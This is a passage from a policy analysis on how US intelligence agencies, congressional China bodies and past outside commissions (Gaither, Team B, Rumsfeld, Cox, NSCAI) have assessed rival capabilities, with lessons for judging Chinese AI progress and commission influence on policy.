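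No intelligence estimate devoted to Chinese AI is public, but Congress could ask for a better assessment than those it has now. It already requires the threat assessment by law, as ODNI (2026) acknowledged to the Senate, and an annual Pentagon report on China's military. In the defense law for fiscal year 2026, it also told the Pentagon to set up a committee on advanced AI, including AGI. The committee's tasks include assessing rivals' progress, and its report is due in early 2027. That report won't substitute for an intelligence estimate, because the Pentagon has its own AI programs to fund.

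### Secrecy, slowness and political pressure

The agencies may be much more specific in private. A classified estimate could give a range of months for the capability gap and name the Chinese laboratories with the most chips. Publishing such details could reveal how the agencies learned them. But outside engineers can't correct mistakes in reports they can't read, so an error such as confusing ChatGPT with the model underneath it could be repeated in later classified reports.

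Formal estimates are also slow to produce, because officials from many agencies have to review them. The delay matters less for something that changes over years, such as the size of a navy, than it does for AI. In the eight months after the 2026 threat assessment, Moonshot alone released Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. An estimate of the capability gap could be out of date before the agencies agreed on its wording.

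The agencies also need people who understand how developers train and test frontier models. AI companies pay such people far more than the government can, and a new employee may wait months for a security clearance. An agency can ask companies for help, but then it depends on the same interested sources as the Select Committee. Staff cuts have made in-house expertise harder to build. In August 2025, Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced plans to cut ODNI's workforce by more than 40 percent.

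Political pressure is a more serious problem, because it can affect an estimate however good the analysts are. Gabbard fired the acting chair and deputy of the National Intelligence Council in May 2025, after the council's judgement on Venezuela contradicted the president. Her office's explanation was that the two officials had politicized intelligence and that she was ending the practice. Officials also told reporters about whistleblower complaints accusing the acting chair of political bias.

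The government's explanation fits poorly with the Venezuela case, in which Gabbard's chief of staff objected to the assessment's political effect, not its evidence. But career officials can slant intelligence, and outsiders can't examine the complaints.

In such disputes, officials who dislike a forecast can use the standards against it, because they can always find one that it doesn't fully meet. In August 2025, Gabbard's office closed the group that wrote *Global Trends*, the council's public report on the next two decades, and said that a draft of the new edition had violated tradecraft standards to promote a political agenda. That may have been true, but readers could not judge it without the draft.

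Gabbard told the House Intelligence Committee in March 2026 that her briefing gave the agencies' assessments and not her "personal views or opinions" (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). The directive requires this separation. But after the firings, members had good reason to ask what the analysts had chosen not to write. Analysts are likely to be cautious in this way about Chinese AI, because the administration loosened its chip rules in January 2026 and a finding that the newly permitted chips were helping China's military would contradict that new policy.

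Members of Congress face political pressure too, but the president can't fire them for publishing a finding he dislikes. In January 2026, for example, the Select Committee's Republican chair criticized Nvidia's help to DeepSeek in a public letter to a Republican administration's commerce secretary.

### Proposals for a comparison office

Some senators have proposed a separate body, the Office of Global Competition Analysis, to compare American technology with that of rivals. It would gather data on critical technologies, innovation and production capacity, and work with private companies. According to BillTrack50 (2022), senators introduced the first version of the bill in June 2022, and it expired when that Congress ended in January 2023.

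In June 2023 Senators Bennet, Young and Warner tried again. In their summary of the bill, *The Global Technology Leadership Act* (2023), they argued that the Pentagon compares American battleships, tanks and aircraft with those of other countries, but that the government had no equivalent process for AI or quantum computing. Young's office added that no single federal agency was evaluating American leadership in these technologies (*Young, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Strengthen U.S. Technology Competitiveness*, 2023). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee (Bill Sponsor, *S. 1873*, 2023), and that Congress ended in January 2025 without enacting it.

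A permanent office could fix some weaknesses of both the agencies and Congress's China bodies. It could publish most of its work, hire engineers as well as policy analysts, and update the same measurements every few months. It could also check its forecasts against what happened, which would show whether its methods worked. The Select Committee can't plan long-term work with the same confidence, because the House has to renew it every two years.

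The office would not automatically be independent, though. Under the 2022 bill, the director of the White House science office would help set its priorities. An administration that didn't want to know how its chip sales were affecting Chinese AI could direct the office to study something else. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring a fixed set of comparisons every year, setting their publication dates in law, and giving the office's director a fixed term.

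CAISI already does part of this work by testing Chinese and American models on the same tasks. But it can test only the models it can obtain, and its published comparisons don't show what Chinese companies are keeping private, how many chips they have or how widely Chinese factories use AI. CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, so its findings can help or embarrass the officials above it.

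## How well did earlier outside assessments of rivals do?

Presidents and members of Congress have asked outsiders to check the intelligence agencies' work since the 1950s, often because they suspected the agencies had missed a danger. People on both sides of the argument about Chinese AI now cite the results. Garrison Lovely compared the Commission's AGI proposal to the false "missile gap", while the chairmen behind the 2026 joint report pointed to Huawei. The table lists five of the best-known outside assessments, all by groups that could see classified material.

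| Assessment | Kind of body | Who chose the members | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaither committee, 1957 | Executive | Officials and science advisers under President Eisenhower | Classified briefings |
| Team B, 1976 | Executive | The director of central intelligence, at the urging of a presidential advisory board | The data behind the official estimate |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | Outside experts, under an act of Congress | Congressional leaders of both parties nominated them and the director of central intelligence appointed them | Data and experts from all the agencies |
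| Cox Committee, 1999 | Congress | House leaders | Classified material and witnesses |
| House Intelligence Committee on Huawei and ZTE, 2012 | Congress | House leaders | Classified material and interviews with both companies |

### The Gaither committee and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can fly more than 5,500 kilometers. Weeks later, a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. On November 7, while Americans were still absorbing the news, a panel first chaired by H. Rowan Gaither gave the National Security Council a top secret report.

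The council had asked in April for a study of fallout shelters and other civil defense proposals, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. More than ninety people took part, and they extended the study to the whole nuclear balance. The Gaither Committee wrote in *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957) that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch an ICBM attack to which America's bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable". It said the risk would be "unacceptable" if the country failed to act at once.

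The intelligence agencies also overestimated Soviet missile strength. In 1958 they estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs within a few years. By September 1961, with photographs from the first spy satellites, they had cut their estimate of Soviet ICBM launchers to between 10 and 25, which meant the United States was ahead. In this case the outsiders and the officials made much the same mistake because neither could see how many missiles the Soviet Union was building.

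The committee did better at assessing American forces, which its members could inspect. Bombers parked on a few airfields are vulnerable even to a small number of missiles, so its advice to keep them ready to take off within 7 to 22 minutes made sense whether or not a missile gap existed. The case for the larger program depended more on how serious the threat was. According to War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College, the committee concentrated almost exclusively on a nuclear strike on the United States.

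Eisenhower rejected the nationwide shelter program. But the belief in a gap spread, and RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that it influenced the very close 1960 presidential election and set patterns in the arms race that outlasted the Cold War. When the Joint Committee on Defense Production (1976) reprinted the Gaither report, its letter of transmittal said that few documents had influenced American strategic thinking as much.

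### Team B

After the missile gap, the agencies overcorrected and repeatedly underestimated during the 1960s how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would deploy. By the 1970s, critics had good reason to want a second opinion. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board asked for one, but William Colby, then director of central intelligence, resisted. He found it hard to see how an ad hoc group could produce a more thorough assessment than the agencies. The board asked again in April 1976, and Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to what the board called an experiment in "competitive analysis".

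Outside teams examined Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. "Team B" usually refers to the team on strategic objectives. Its mandate, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), was to look independently at the data behind the official estimate and determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimate stated. This was a poor way to find out which view was right, because nobody asked the team how good a case it could make for the other side. The House gave the Select Committee a similarly one-sided starting point in 2025.

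In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Intelligence Committee considered outside review a legitimate idea and judged that the B teams had made some valid criticisms, especially on technical questions. But it found that the board and the director had set up the exercise so that the team on Soviet objectives reflected only one segment of opinion.

The team's forecasts proved wrong. It predicted that the Soviet Union would have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was about 235. Raymond Garthoff, a Cold War historian quoted in the encyclopedia article *Team B*, reviewed the declassified records and concluded that virtually all of the team's criticisms had been wrong. At the time, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger condemned the assessment, while Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld promoted it. Opponents of arms control used it against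 agreements with Moscow.

### Two panels examine the missile threat

In 1995, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that for the next 15 years no country other than the major declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada. Some members of Congress accused the agencies of playing down the threat for political reasons.

Congress's own auditors faulted the estimate on other grounds. In *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), the GAO (then the General Accounting Office) found that the agencies had worded their main judgement with 100 percent certainty, which their own caveats and gaps in intelligence did not support. The agencies had also not identified their critical assumptions or worked out less likely scenarios, though the estimate did include dissents from several of them.

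Congress also required a review by an outside panel, and the director of central intelligence asked a predecessor, Robert Gates, to chair it. The seven members found no sign of political interference, according to their review of the estimate, which the CIA published as *NIE 95-19* (1996). But they called leaving out Alaska and Hawaii "foolish from every possible perspective" and said the analysts had paid too little attention to cruise missiles and to short-range missiles launched from ships.

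Yet the panel thought the agencies had a stronger case on ICBMs than they had presented in the estimate. China had needed more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs. Even a country that bought the parts would have to make them work together and build a warhead that could survive re-entry. The panel concluded that the United States was unlikely to face an ICBM developed in the Third World before 2010, even allowing for foreign help.

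In the defense law for fiscal year 1997, Congress set up another panel, chaired by Rumsfeld. Republicans named six of its nine members, breaking with the tradition of dividing seats proportionally between the parties, according to *Rumsfeld Reprise?* (Thielmann 2003). But the panel included Richard Garwin, a physicist and prominent skeptic of national missile defense, and the members said they had started with different views about how to respond to the threat. They had six months and access to data and experts throughout the government, and they were not asked for policy recommendations.

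The Rumsfeld Commission unanimously reached a very different conclusion from the Gates panel. Its *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* warned on July 15, 1998, that North Korea and Iran would be able to inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. For several of those years, Washington might not know about such a decision.

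### The five-year clock

The commissioners gave three main reasons for expecting faster progress than the agencies did. New missile powers didn't need the accuracy, reliability or numbers that the United States and the Soviet Union had wanted. They could get extensive help from abroad, which was already speeding up Iran's program. They were also getting better at hiding their work.

These are good reasons to think a determined government might move faster than earlier ones had. They don't show how likely any government was to try and to succeed. George Tenet, by then director of central intelligence, wrote to members of Congress on the day the report was released that the two sides differed more over when particular threats would appear than over whether there was a serious threat (Tenet 1998). According to the Arms Control Association, Robert Walpole, the senior intelligence officer for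 missiles, said the two sides' methods differed in that the CIA had stated how likely each scenario was and the Rumsfeld Commission had not.

The five-year claim is also very hard to test. If a country has no ICBM ten years after the report, either the commissioners were wrong about how long the work takes or the country decided late to build one. By the commissioners' own account, outsiders might not know when it decided. Michael Kuiken's assumption that China's best AI is "behind the curtain" has the same weakness.

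Elsewhere the commissioners were more definite, writing that North Korea and Iran each placed "a high priority on threatening U.S. territory" and were "even now pursuing" advanced missiles for the purpose. A reader would reasonably have concluded that both countries had already decided to build such missiles, and would have expected them by about 2003.

### North Korea's rocket

On August 31, 1998, less than seven weeks after the report came out, North Korea launched a three-stage rocket, the Taepo Dong-1. The third stage failed, and its satellite never reached orbit. The agencies had expected two stages and learned about the third only from the launch.

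Many people took this as proof that the commissioners had been right. At an event recorded in the Heritage Foundation's *The Growing Ballistic Missile Threat*, the speaker introducing three of them said that the ink was "hardly dry" when world events began to validate the report. The speaker cited the North Korean launch, an Iranian missile test, and the nuclear tests by India and Pakistan, though the nuclear tests had taken place in May, two months before the report.

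The Iranian test bore out the commissioners' judgment that Iran might test its Shahab-3 missile at any time, though the missile's range of 1,300 kilometers is far too short to reach the United States. The surprise over the third stage also supported their warning about hidden progress.

The launch was much weaker evidence on the main dispute. In March 1998 the agencies had judged it unlikely that countries other than Russia, China "and perhaps North Korea" would deploy an ICBM able to reach any part of the United States before 2010. Walpole said the CIA and the commissioners agreed about North Korea's missile capabilities. Their forecasts differed over countries such as Iran and Iraq. The North Korean launch could show that one poor country had learned to separate the stages of a rocket and that others might buy the technology, but it was little help in predicting how soon Iran or Iraq would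 build an ICBM.

### From "likely" to "could"

The agencies changed their next estimate considerably. According to the unclassified summary, the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999), analysts took the Rumsfeld Commission's recommendations into account. They gave prominent space to what each country could do, as well as what it was likely to do, and extended the forecast from 2010 to 2015. They also dated a new threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment, and acknowledged that this made threats appear a few years earlier.

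That last change is easy to defend, because a country that wants only to frighten Washington may need just one or two missiles and might threaten to use them after a single successful test. But it also made the threat appear closer without any change in the missiles themselves, so a reader comparing the 1995 and 1999 estimates could easily mistake the new definition for new evidence.

The move towards "could" is harder to defend. In the summary's key points on Iraq, most analysts judged that the country could test an ICBM with a light payload in a few years if it began work immediately. They thought this less likely than a later test of a larger missile, but a worried member of Congress would remember "in a few years". Some of the agencies' own analysts objected that emphasizing what countries "could" develop gave implausible developments too much credence. The summary noted their objection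 in a parenthesis near the beginning.

To Thielmann, the new approach appeared to be an effort to appease Republican critics in Congress. He was not a neutral judge, because he had worked in the State Department's intelligence bureau, the only agency that dissented publicly from the newer, more alarming line. Tenet's letter supports a more charitable explanation, that contact with the commissioners had led the agencies to reconsider how they described uncertainty and alternative scenarios. Both explanations may be true. The agencies did at least disclose the differences from earlier reports in U.S. Intelligence Community (2000) testimony.

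### The predictions and the tests

| Country | Rumsfeld Commission, July 1998 | Agencies, September 1999 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | ICBM within about five years of a decision | Taepo Dong-2 test probably in 1999, unless delayed for political reasons | Taepo Dong-2 failed in 2006; first successful ICBM test in July 2017 |
| Iran | ICBM within about five years of a decision | First ICBM test somewhere between "likely before 2010" and less than an even chance by 2015 | No known ICBM test by November 2026 |
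| Iraq | ICBM within about ten years of a decision | First ICBM test somewhere between "likely before 2015" and "unlikely before 2015" | No test before the US invasion of 2003 |

By the summer of 2003, five years after the report, none of the emerging missile states had tested a missile with even half the range of an ICBM. Thielmann called the commissioners "spectacularly wrong" about their main premise. He acknowledged that they might have misjudged the countries' intentions, the speed of their progress, or both.

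North Korea's delay was partly political, because it stopped testing long-range missiles for several years while it negotiated. But when it launched a Taepo Dong-2 in 2006, the missile exploded after 40 seconds, according to the South China Morning Post's *Key dates in North Korea's missile development*. It did not put a satellite into orbit until December 2012. The ICBM it tested in July 2017, 19 years after the Rumsfeld report, could fly up to 7,000 kilometers, far enough to reach Alaska, according to CSIS's *North Korea Tests ICBM*. The commissioners were right that North Korea wanted such a weapon and would eventually get one. Their five-year figure could still be correct if North Korea decided to build an ICBM in 2012, but then they were wrong to write that it was already pursuing one in earnest in 1998.

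Iran's case is clearer. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency counted no deployed Iranian ICBMs in a May 2025 report. In March 2026, Iran fired two missiles towards Diego Garcia, an island base about 4,000 kilometers away, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian officials demand Khamenei order ICBM development*. That would be well beyond the 2,000-kilometer limit Iran had set itself, but still short of an ICBM's range. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said in November that they had lifted the limit, according to Israel National News' *IRGC-linked outlet says Iran could develop missiles that reach US* (2026). In March 2026, nearly 28 years after the Rumsfeld report, ODNI still described an Iranian ICBM as a future possibility, telling the Senate that Iran had technology it could use to begin developing a militarily viable one before 2035, if it tried.

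The agencies' split over Iran allows a rough comparison of their own analysts. On an ICBM test by 2015, one group said "very likely", another thought the chance better than even, and another thought it less than even. If those phrases mean 88, 60 and 40 percent, the groups' Brier scores (lower is better) are:

- Very likely: (0.88 − 0)² ≈ 0.77
- Better than even: (0.60 − 0)² = 0.36
- Less than even: (0.40 − 0)² = 0.16

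The percentages are illustrative, and one event isn't enough to judge which group was more skilled. But the skeptics were closest, and readers know about them only because the agencies published the disagreement.

No new country acquired an ICBM by 2010, so the agencies' disputed 1995 estimate, with which the Gates panel had agreed, was correct. The auditors were still right that the agencies had sounded too certain. The Rumsfeld commissioners presented their reasoning vividly but were wrong about the timing.

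Their report had a large effect anyway. Thielmann argues that it and the North Korean launch created a "political tidal wave" that swept away the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defenses. The United States withdrew in 2002. He also credits the report with large increases in spending on defenses against ICBMs.

### The Cox Committee

The House set up the Cox Committee to investigate whether American companies had helped China's missile program while launching satellites on Chinese rockets. Christopher Cox, a California Republican, chaired it, and Norm Dicks of Washington was the senior Democrat. The members widened the inquiry to include computers and nuclear weapons laboratories and approved their report unanimously. They finished it in January 1999, but the public version did not come out until May, after months of alarming news stories.

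The committee's central claim was that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American nuclear weapons. It said the stolen material included classified information on seven warheads and had saved China years of work.

The agencies had just finished their own damage assessment, which was "far more guarded", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Critics Assail Contents of Report on China Spying*. They found no evidence that China had obtained weapons blueprints or design documents. They also couldn't determine how much classified information it had stolen and how much it had learned from newspapers, conferences and other open sources. But in the September 1999 missile estimate, they expected China to have a few tens of mobile missiles with smaller warheads by 2015, "in part influenced by US technology gained through espionage".

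In December 1999, a group of specialists published *The Cox Committee Report*, a Stanford University critique of the committee's evidence. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston examined "problems of fact, evidence, and inference" in the committee's account of Chinese politics. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky addressed the allegations of nuclear theft, and other chapters covered missiles and scientific exchanges.

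Some of the strongest qualifications came from the committee's own members. According to a Carnegie Endowment (1999) commentary, Dicks admitted that the report was a "worst case assessment". A committee can reasonably publish a worst case if it labels it as one. John Spratt, another Democratic member, wrote in *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective* that an early rumor about compromised American encryption had proved unfounded.

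Later evidence supports the agencies' assessment more than the committee's. China had about 20 ICBMs in 1999, and the mobile missile it tested that August did not enter service until about 2006. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a scientist at the Los Alamos laboratory, but prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information, which ended the case. Outsiders still don't know how much Chinese designers learned from stolen secrets. In late 1999, with that question unsettled, Congress created a new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, to run the weapons laboratories.

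### Huawei and ZTE

In February 2011 Huawei published an open letter denying that its equipment was a security risk and inviting the US government to investigate its operations. The House Intelligence Committee did so, in an investigation that damaged the company and also covered ZTE, China's other large maker of network equipment.

The House Intelligence Committee's investigators had unusual access to the companies. They interviewed officials at both companies' headquarters, committee members flew to Hong Kong to meet senior executives, and both companies testified at an open hearing, according to the committee's *Chairman Rogers and Ranking Member Ruppersberger Warn American Companies*. The hearing was the first time Chinese executives had testified before Congress.

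*Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (Rogers and Ruppersberger, 2012) found that China had the "means, opportunity, and motive" to use telecommunications companies for malicious purposes. It gave no public figure for how likely this was and no public example of Beijing using Huawei's or ZTE's equipment to spy on Americans. It recommended that regulators block the two companies' mergers and acquisitions in the United States and that government systems exclude their equipment (Pennington, 2012, *US panel*). ZTE objected that the committee had looked at where vendors were based instead of how secure their equipment was, and had ignored Western vendors whose products were made in Chinese factories (Converge Digest).

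The executive branch was more cautious in public. Reuters reported that same month that a review ordered by the White House had found security weaknesses in Huawei's equipment but no clear evidence that the company had spied for China. Later evidence fits both accounts. British engineers who inspected Huawei's software reported serious defects in 2019 but did not blame the Chinese state for them. ZTE pleaded guilty in 2017 to illegally sending American technology to Iran, a country the committee had asked about. No public evidence shows that either company planted a backdoor in American networks on Beijing's orders.

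The committee's central claim therefore still stands, mainly because it was about means and motive, which can exist even if no one acts on them. Means and motive were a sensible basis for deciding whom to trust with a phone network, since a buyer can choose another supplier without proving that the first one is spying. In 2018 Congress barred federal agencies from buying the companies' equipment.

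### When outsiders helped and when they misled

Outsiders were most useful when they examined how the agencies had reached their conclusions. The Gates panel noticed that analysts had dismissed some threats without asking why a country might pursue them. Team B made useful technical criticisms. The Rumsfeld commissioners pushed the agencies to think harder about foreign help and concealment, and *Speech by Robert D. Walpole* called a number of their recommendations excellent. By the time the Rumsfeld report came out, Tenet had ordered that all the agencies' strategic analysis include "red teaming", in which analysts look for ways an adversary might surprise them.

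Earlier outside assessments did worse when they treated a possible danger as an expected one. The Gaither committee, Team B and the Rumsfeld Commission all had good reasons to worry about an adversary's hidden progress, but they gave readers too little help in judging how probable it was. Kuiken's case for an AGI program resembles theirs. The possibility that China is secretly ahead justifies looking harder, but earlier cases suggest that secret progress is often slower than outsiders fear.

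Bipartisan agreement did little to protect against error. Members with different politics voted unanimously for both the Rumsfeld and Cox reports. The Commission's unanimous votes on its annual reports are therefore better evidence that the reports are nonpartisan than that they are accurate. Access to classified information did not guarantee accuracy either, so the classified briefings behind the 2026 joint report are only a modest reason to trust its broader conclusions.

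The choice of members and questions seems to have mattered more, though the two are hard to separate. The Gates and Rumsfeld panels studied much the same threat within two years of each other. Both had access to secret intelligence, and each was unanimous. The director of central intelligence chose Gates, whose panel was reviewing an estimate. Congressional leaders who doubted the agencies chose most of the Rumsfeld commissioners, whose task was to look for threats. Rumsfeld's panel was more alarmed, as one could have guessed from who appointed each panel and why.

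### Why there is no success rate

Four of the five assessments exaggerated, but five cases are too few to estimate how often outside assessments are wrong. Even if the five were a random sample of all such assessments, the 95 percent confidence interval around the 80 percent error rate would run from about 28 to 99 percent, so most such assessments could still be right.

These assessments are not a random sample. People remember them because they were frightening and influential, and because critics later found faults in them. Hardly anyone remembers the Gates panel, which largely agreed with the agencies and was right about the date. Historians can also check a prominent false alarm more easily than a little-known warning that led officials to fix a problem before it grew.

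The cases are also not independent. Rumsfeld promoted Team B's work in 1976 and led the missile commission 22 years later, and Paul Wolfowitz served on both panels. The two panels may have made similar mistakes because the people involved were similar and held similar views of the intelligence agencies.

Scoring these assessments also requires judgment. The Rumsfeld Commission was right about North Korea's ambitions but wrong about the timing, and the 2003 invasion made the commission's forecast for Iraq untestable. An American response, such as sanctions, diplomacy or better defenses, might also delay a missile that would otherwise have appeared when predicted.

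A fairer test would cover every outside assessment from a fixed period, including the unremarkable ones, with each checkable claim written down before anyone looks up what happened. The annual reports on China that the Commission has published since 2002 would be a good place to start.

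## How much do the reports change policy?

The Rumsfeld Commission helped to change American missile policy even though it got its timetable wrong. An accurate report on Chinese AI could still change nothing, because neither the Commission nor the Select Committee can make Congress or the president act. Their influence is hard to measure because others are usually calling for similar measures. While they were writing about Chinese AI, companies, agencies, journalists and other members of Congress were recommending many of the same steps.

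Four questions help to separate influence from coincidence:

1. Did the policy come after the report?
2. Does it share the report's wording or unusual details?
3. Do the officials who made the policy credit the report?
4. Would it probably have happened anyway?

A report can't have influenced a policy adopted before it, but coming first doesn't prove influence. In November 2024 the Commission recommended ending the duty exemption for low-value packages from China, and in 2025 President Trump ended it. But the Biden administration had already announced plans to narrow the exemption, and members of both parties had proposed bills on it. Distinctive wording that appears in both a report and a policy is better evidence. It also helps if officials credit the report, although a politician may cite a bipartisan report to defend a decision made for other reasons.

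The fourth question matters most, because a report's influence is the difference it made:

influence = (chance of the policy with the report) − (chance without it)

If a ban had a 90 percent chance of passing without a report and a 95 percent chance with it, the report added five percentage points, even if every sponsor quoted it. Nobody can directly observe the chance of passing without the report. The best way to estimate it is to look for earlier bills, other advocates and decisions already under way.

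### Routes from a report to a policy

A commission can change policy most directly by drafting the law itself. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created in 2018 to study cyber defense, turned 54 of its 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft bills. *Recipe for Success* (2025), published by FDD, a Washington think tank that continues the commission's work, reports that 22 of the commission's provisions became law nine months after it published its findings. Mark Montgomery, the commission's executive director, said "people who were looking to fill their NDAA trough had our stuff," referring to the annual defense authorization act.

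Recommendations that become law usually do so through the NDAA, the annual defense bill, because Congress reliably passes it. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, found that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release had gone through this bill. Someone on the right committee still has to add each provision. Solarium had four sitting members of Congress, including Jim Langevin, who chaired a House Armed Services subcommittee, and Angus King, who sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee. The US-China Commission has none. The Select Committee is made up entirely of sitting members, and although it can't amend bills itself, they can propose its ideas in the other committees on which they serve.

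Hearings and letters can have effects even if no law follows. A company that receives a letter from a committee with subpoena power has to decide what to disclose, and may change its behavior to avoid trouble. After the Select Committee sent Nvidia a letter in 2025, the company eventually handed over documents about its help to DeepSeek, which the chair used to press the commerce secretary.

Much of the Commission's persuasion happens in private. Michael Kuiken told ChinaTalk that the commissioners talk regularly with officials such as the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department. Commissioners also circulated the 2024 report among lawmakers and administration officials, according to Axios. Outsiders can't see what these conversations achieve, so anyone who looks only for public credit will miss some of the Commission's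 influence.

People can also carry ideas into government. Jacob Helberg, who argued for the AGI program as a commissioner, took a senior economic post at the State Department in 2025. He had already built a network of technology executives and politicians, and told the Daily Herald that his "strategy of being everywhere" had helped the group achieve its goals. Critics thought the group was promoting its own technologies as the answer to foreign threats. If Helberg changes policy at the State Department, it will be hard to tell how much the Commission's reports contributed.

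Press coverage can renew interest in a neglected report. In January 2001 a commission led by two former senators, Gary Hart and Warren Rudman, warned of a direct attack on American soil and proposed a homeland security agency. Journalists barely covered it. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (2011), influential journalists drew attention to the report after September 11, and Senator Joseph Lieberman invited the co-chairs to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal. Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in November 2002. One congressional aide said the department would not exist without the commission.

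### Jordan Tama's study of commissions

That interview comes from the most thorough study of the subject. Jordan Tama, a political scientist at American University, examined 51 national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. He interviewed 209 commissioners, staff members and other officials, and wrote case studies of panels on terrorism.

Tama measured a commission's influence in two ways, according to reviews of his book by Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*. He checked whether the government had adopted its main recommendations, wholly or partly, within two years. He also asked interviewees to rate its impact on policy from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median commission scored 2.95. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a 1992 commission on women in the armed forces lowest, at 1.33.

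A crisis made the most difference to whether a commission's recommendations were adopted. Officials who need to respond to a disaster often can't agree on what to do, and a bipartisan panel gives them a plan they can all support. Without a crisis, agencies and interest groups that prefer the status quo can usually block change. FDD reports that commissions the executive branch created after a crisis had about half of their recommendations adopted on average, while those without a crisis had about 31 percent fully adopted.

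Commissions created by the executive branch were more successful at changing policy than those created by Congress, partly because Congress takes longer to appoint members and may miss its opportunity. Narrow mandates, unanimous reports and persistent lobbying afterwards also helped. Political credibility mattered more than technical expertise, which helps explain how the Commission won attention for an AGI proposal even though the chapter behind it contained technical errors.

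These patterns have exceptions. The 9/11 Commission had the highest score, even though Congress created it and gave it a broad mandate. Its members lobbied for their proposals long after the commission closed.

Tama's results probably overstate how much policy change commissions cause. People who served on a commission have reason to rate its impact generously. An adopted idea may also predate the commission that recommended it. The 9/11 Commission proposed a director of national intelligence, but versions of that proposal go back at least to 1971. Congress also weakened the new director's control over budgets and staff, so a recommendation can count as adopted even after lawmakers have removed much of its force. Tama did not try to judge whether the adopted policies were good.

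Tama defines a commission as a temporary panel with at least one private citizen. Neither of Congress's China bodies fits, because the Commission is permanent and the Select Committee consists entirely of politicians, but his findings are still a useful guide. Congress created the Commission, gave it a very broad mandate and did not tie it to any crisis, all of which predict modest influence. If it did as well as the average commission without a crisis, Congress would fully adopt about ten of its 32 recommendations from 2024. Trade lawyers at Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg wrote that year that its recommendations often lead to no action. However, the Commission reports every year, so it can repeat a proposal until the politics change.

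The Select Committee's DeepSeek report had better prospects. It covered one company, leaders of both parties released it, and it appeared within three months of an event that had frightened Washington. Its main disadvantage was that it came from a congressional committee. In *Members of Congress want a commission to investigate the Capitol invasion*, published by Good Authority, Tama argued that congressional investigations are less effective than independent commissions because of partisan fighting and because no single committee has authority over every part of a problem. Partisan fighting was only a minor obstacle on DeepSeek, but divided authority was a larger one, since other committees control the bills on chips and government purchasing.

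### The trouble with adoption rates

An adoption rate depends on who is counting and what they count as adopted. FDD compares Tama's 31 percent with Solarium's record of 58 percent within two years. But the 58 percent includes partly implemented recommendations, while the 31 percent covers only full adoption, so the comparison makes Solarium look better than it should. Counts of the Solarium proposals in the 2021 defense law also differ, with FDD counting 22 provisions and Tama 25 recommendations.

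Adoption can also reverse. Ma (2025), in *2025 Annual Report on Implementation*, found that the government had fully implemented about 35 percent of Solarium's original recommendations, down from 48 percent a year earlier. Another 34 percent were close to implementation. In the same month, FDD's memo said that three-quarters had been implemented, although FDD also houses the project behind Ma's report.

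The US-China Commission's website lets readers search its recommendations by topic, type and date, but the search doesn't show which ones Congress adopted. An annual list of recommendations, with the relevant section of law beside each one adopted, would be easy to produce. It would also be more useful than the percentage adopted, because Congress might adopt ten minor reporting requirements and ignore the one proposal that would have changed policy.

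### The National Security Commission on AI

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is the strongest case of a commission shaping American AI policy. Congress created it in 2018, and it closed on October 1, 2021. Members of Congress named 12 of its 15 commissioners, the Pentagon two and the Commerce Department one. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and the members included senior executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google.

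NSCAI began proposing laws before it published its final report. By its own count, the defense bill that Congress passed in December 2020 included 19 of its recommendations, according to WIRED's *This Group Pushed More AI in US Security—and Boosted Big Tech* (2021). One made the head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center report directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Another required the Pentagon to use an existing exchange program to bring in AI specialists from technology companies. The 756-page final report followed in March 2021, with draft bills for Congress and draft executive orders for the president.

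NSCAI also had well-placed supporters in Congress. Langevin and Elise Stefanik, the senior Democrat and Republican on the House subcommittee for military technology, had led the effort to create it, according to MeriTalk. They then wrote 11 amendments to the next defense bill to carry out its recommendations, and the House Armed Services Committee adopted them by voice vote (Vote Smart's *Langevin, Stefanik Amendments on Artificial Intelligence and National Security*). Government departments lent staff to NSCAI, so some of the people who would have to carry out its ideas had helped develop them.

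Congress required the secretary of defense to report every year for two years on each NSCAI recommendation about the department, according to the provision reproduced in ETO AGORA's *FY2022 NDAA, Section 247*. The secretary had to say when and with what resources the Pentagon would implement each recommendation, or explain why it would not. Officials have no similar obligation to respond to the US-China Commission's proposals.

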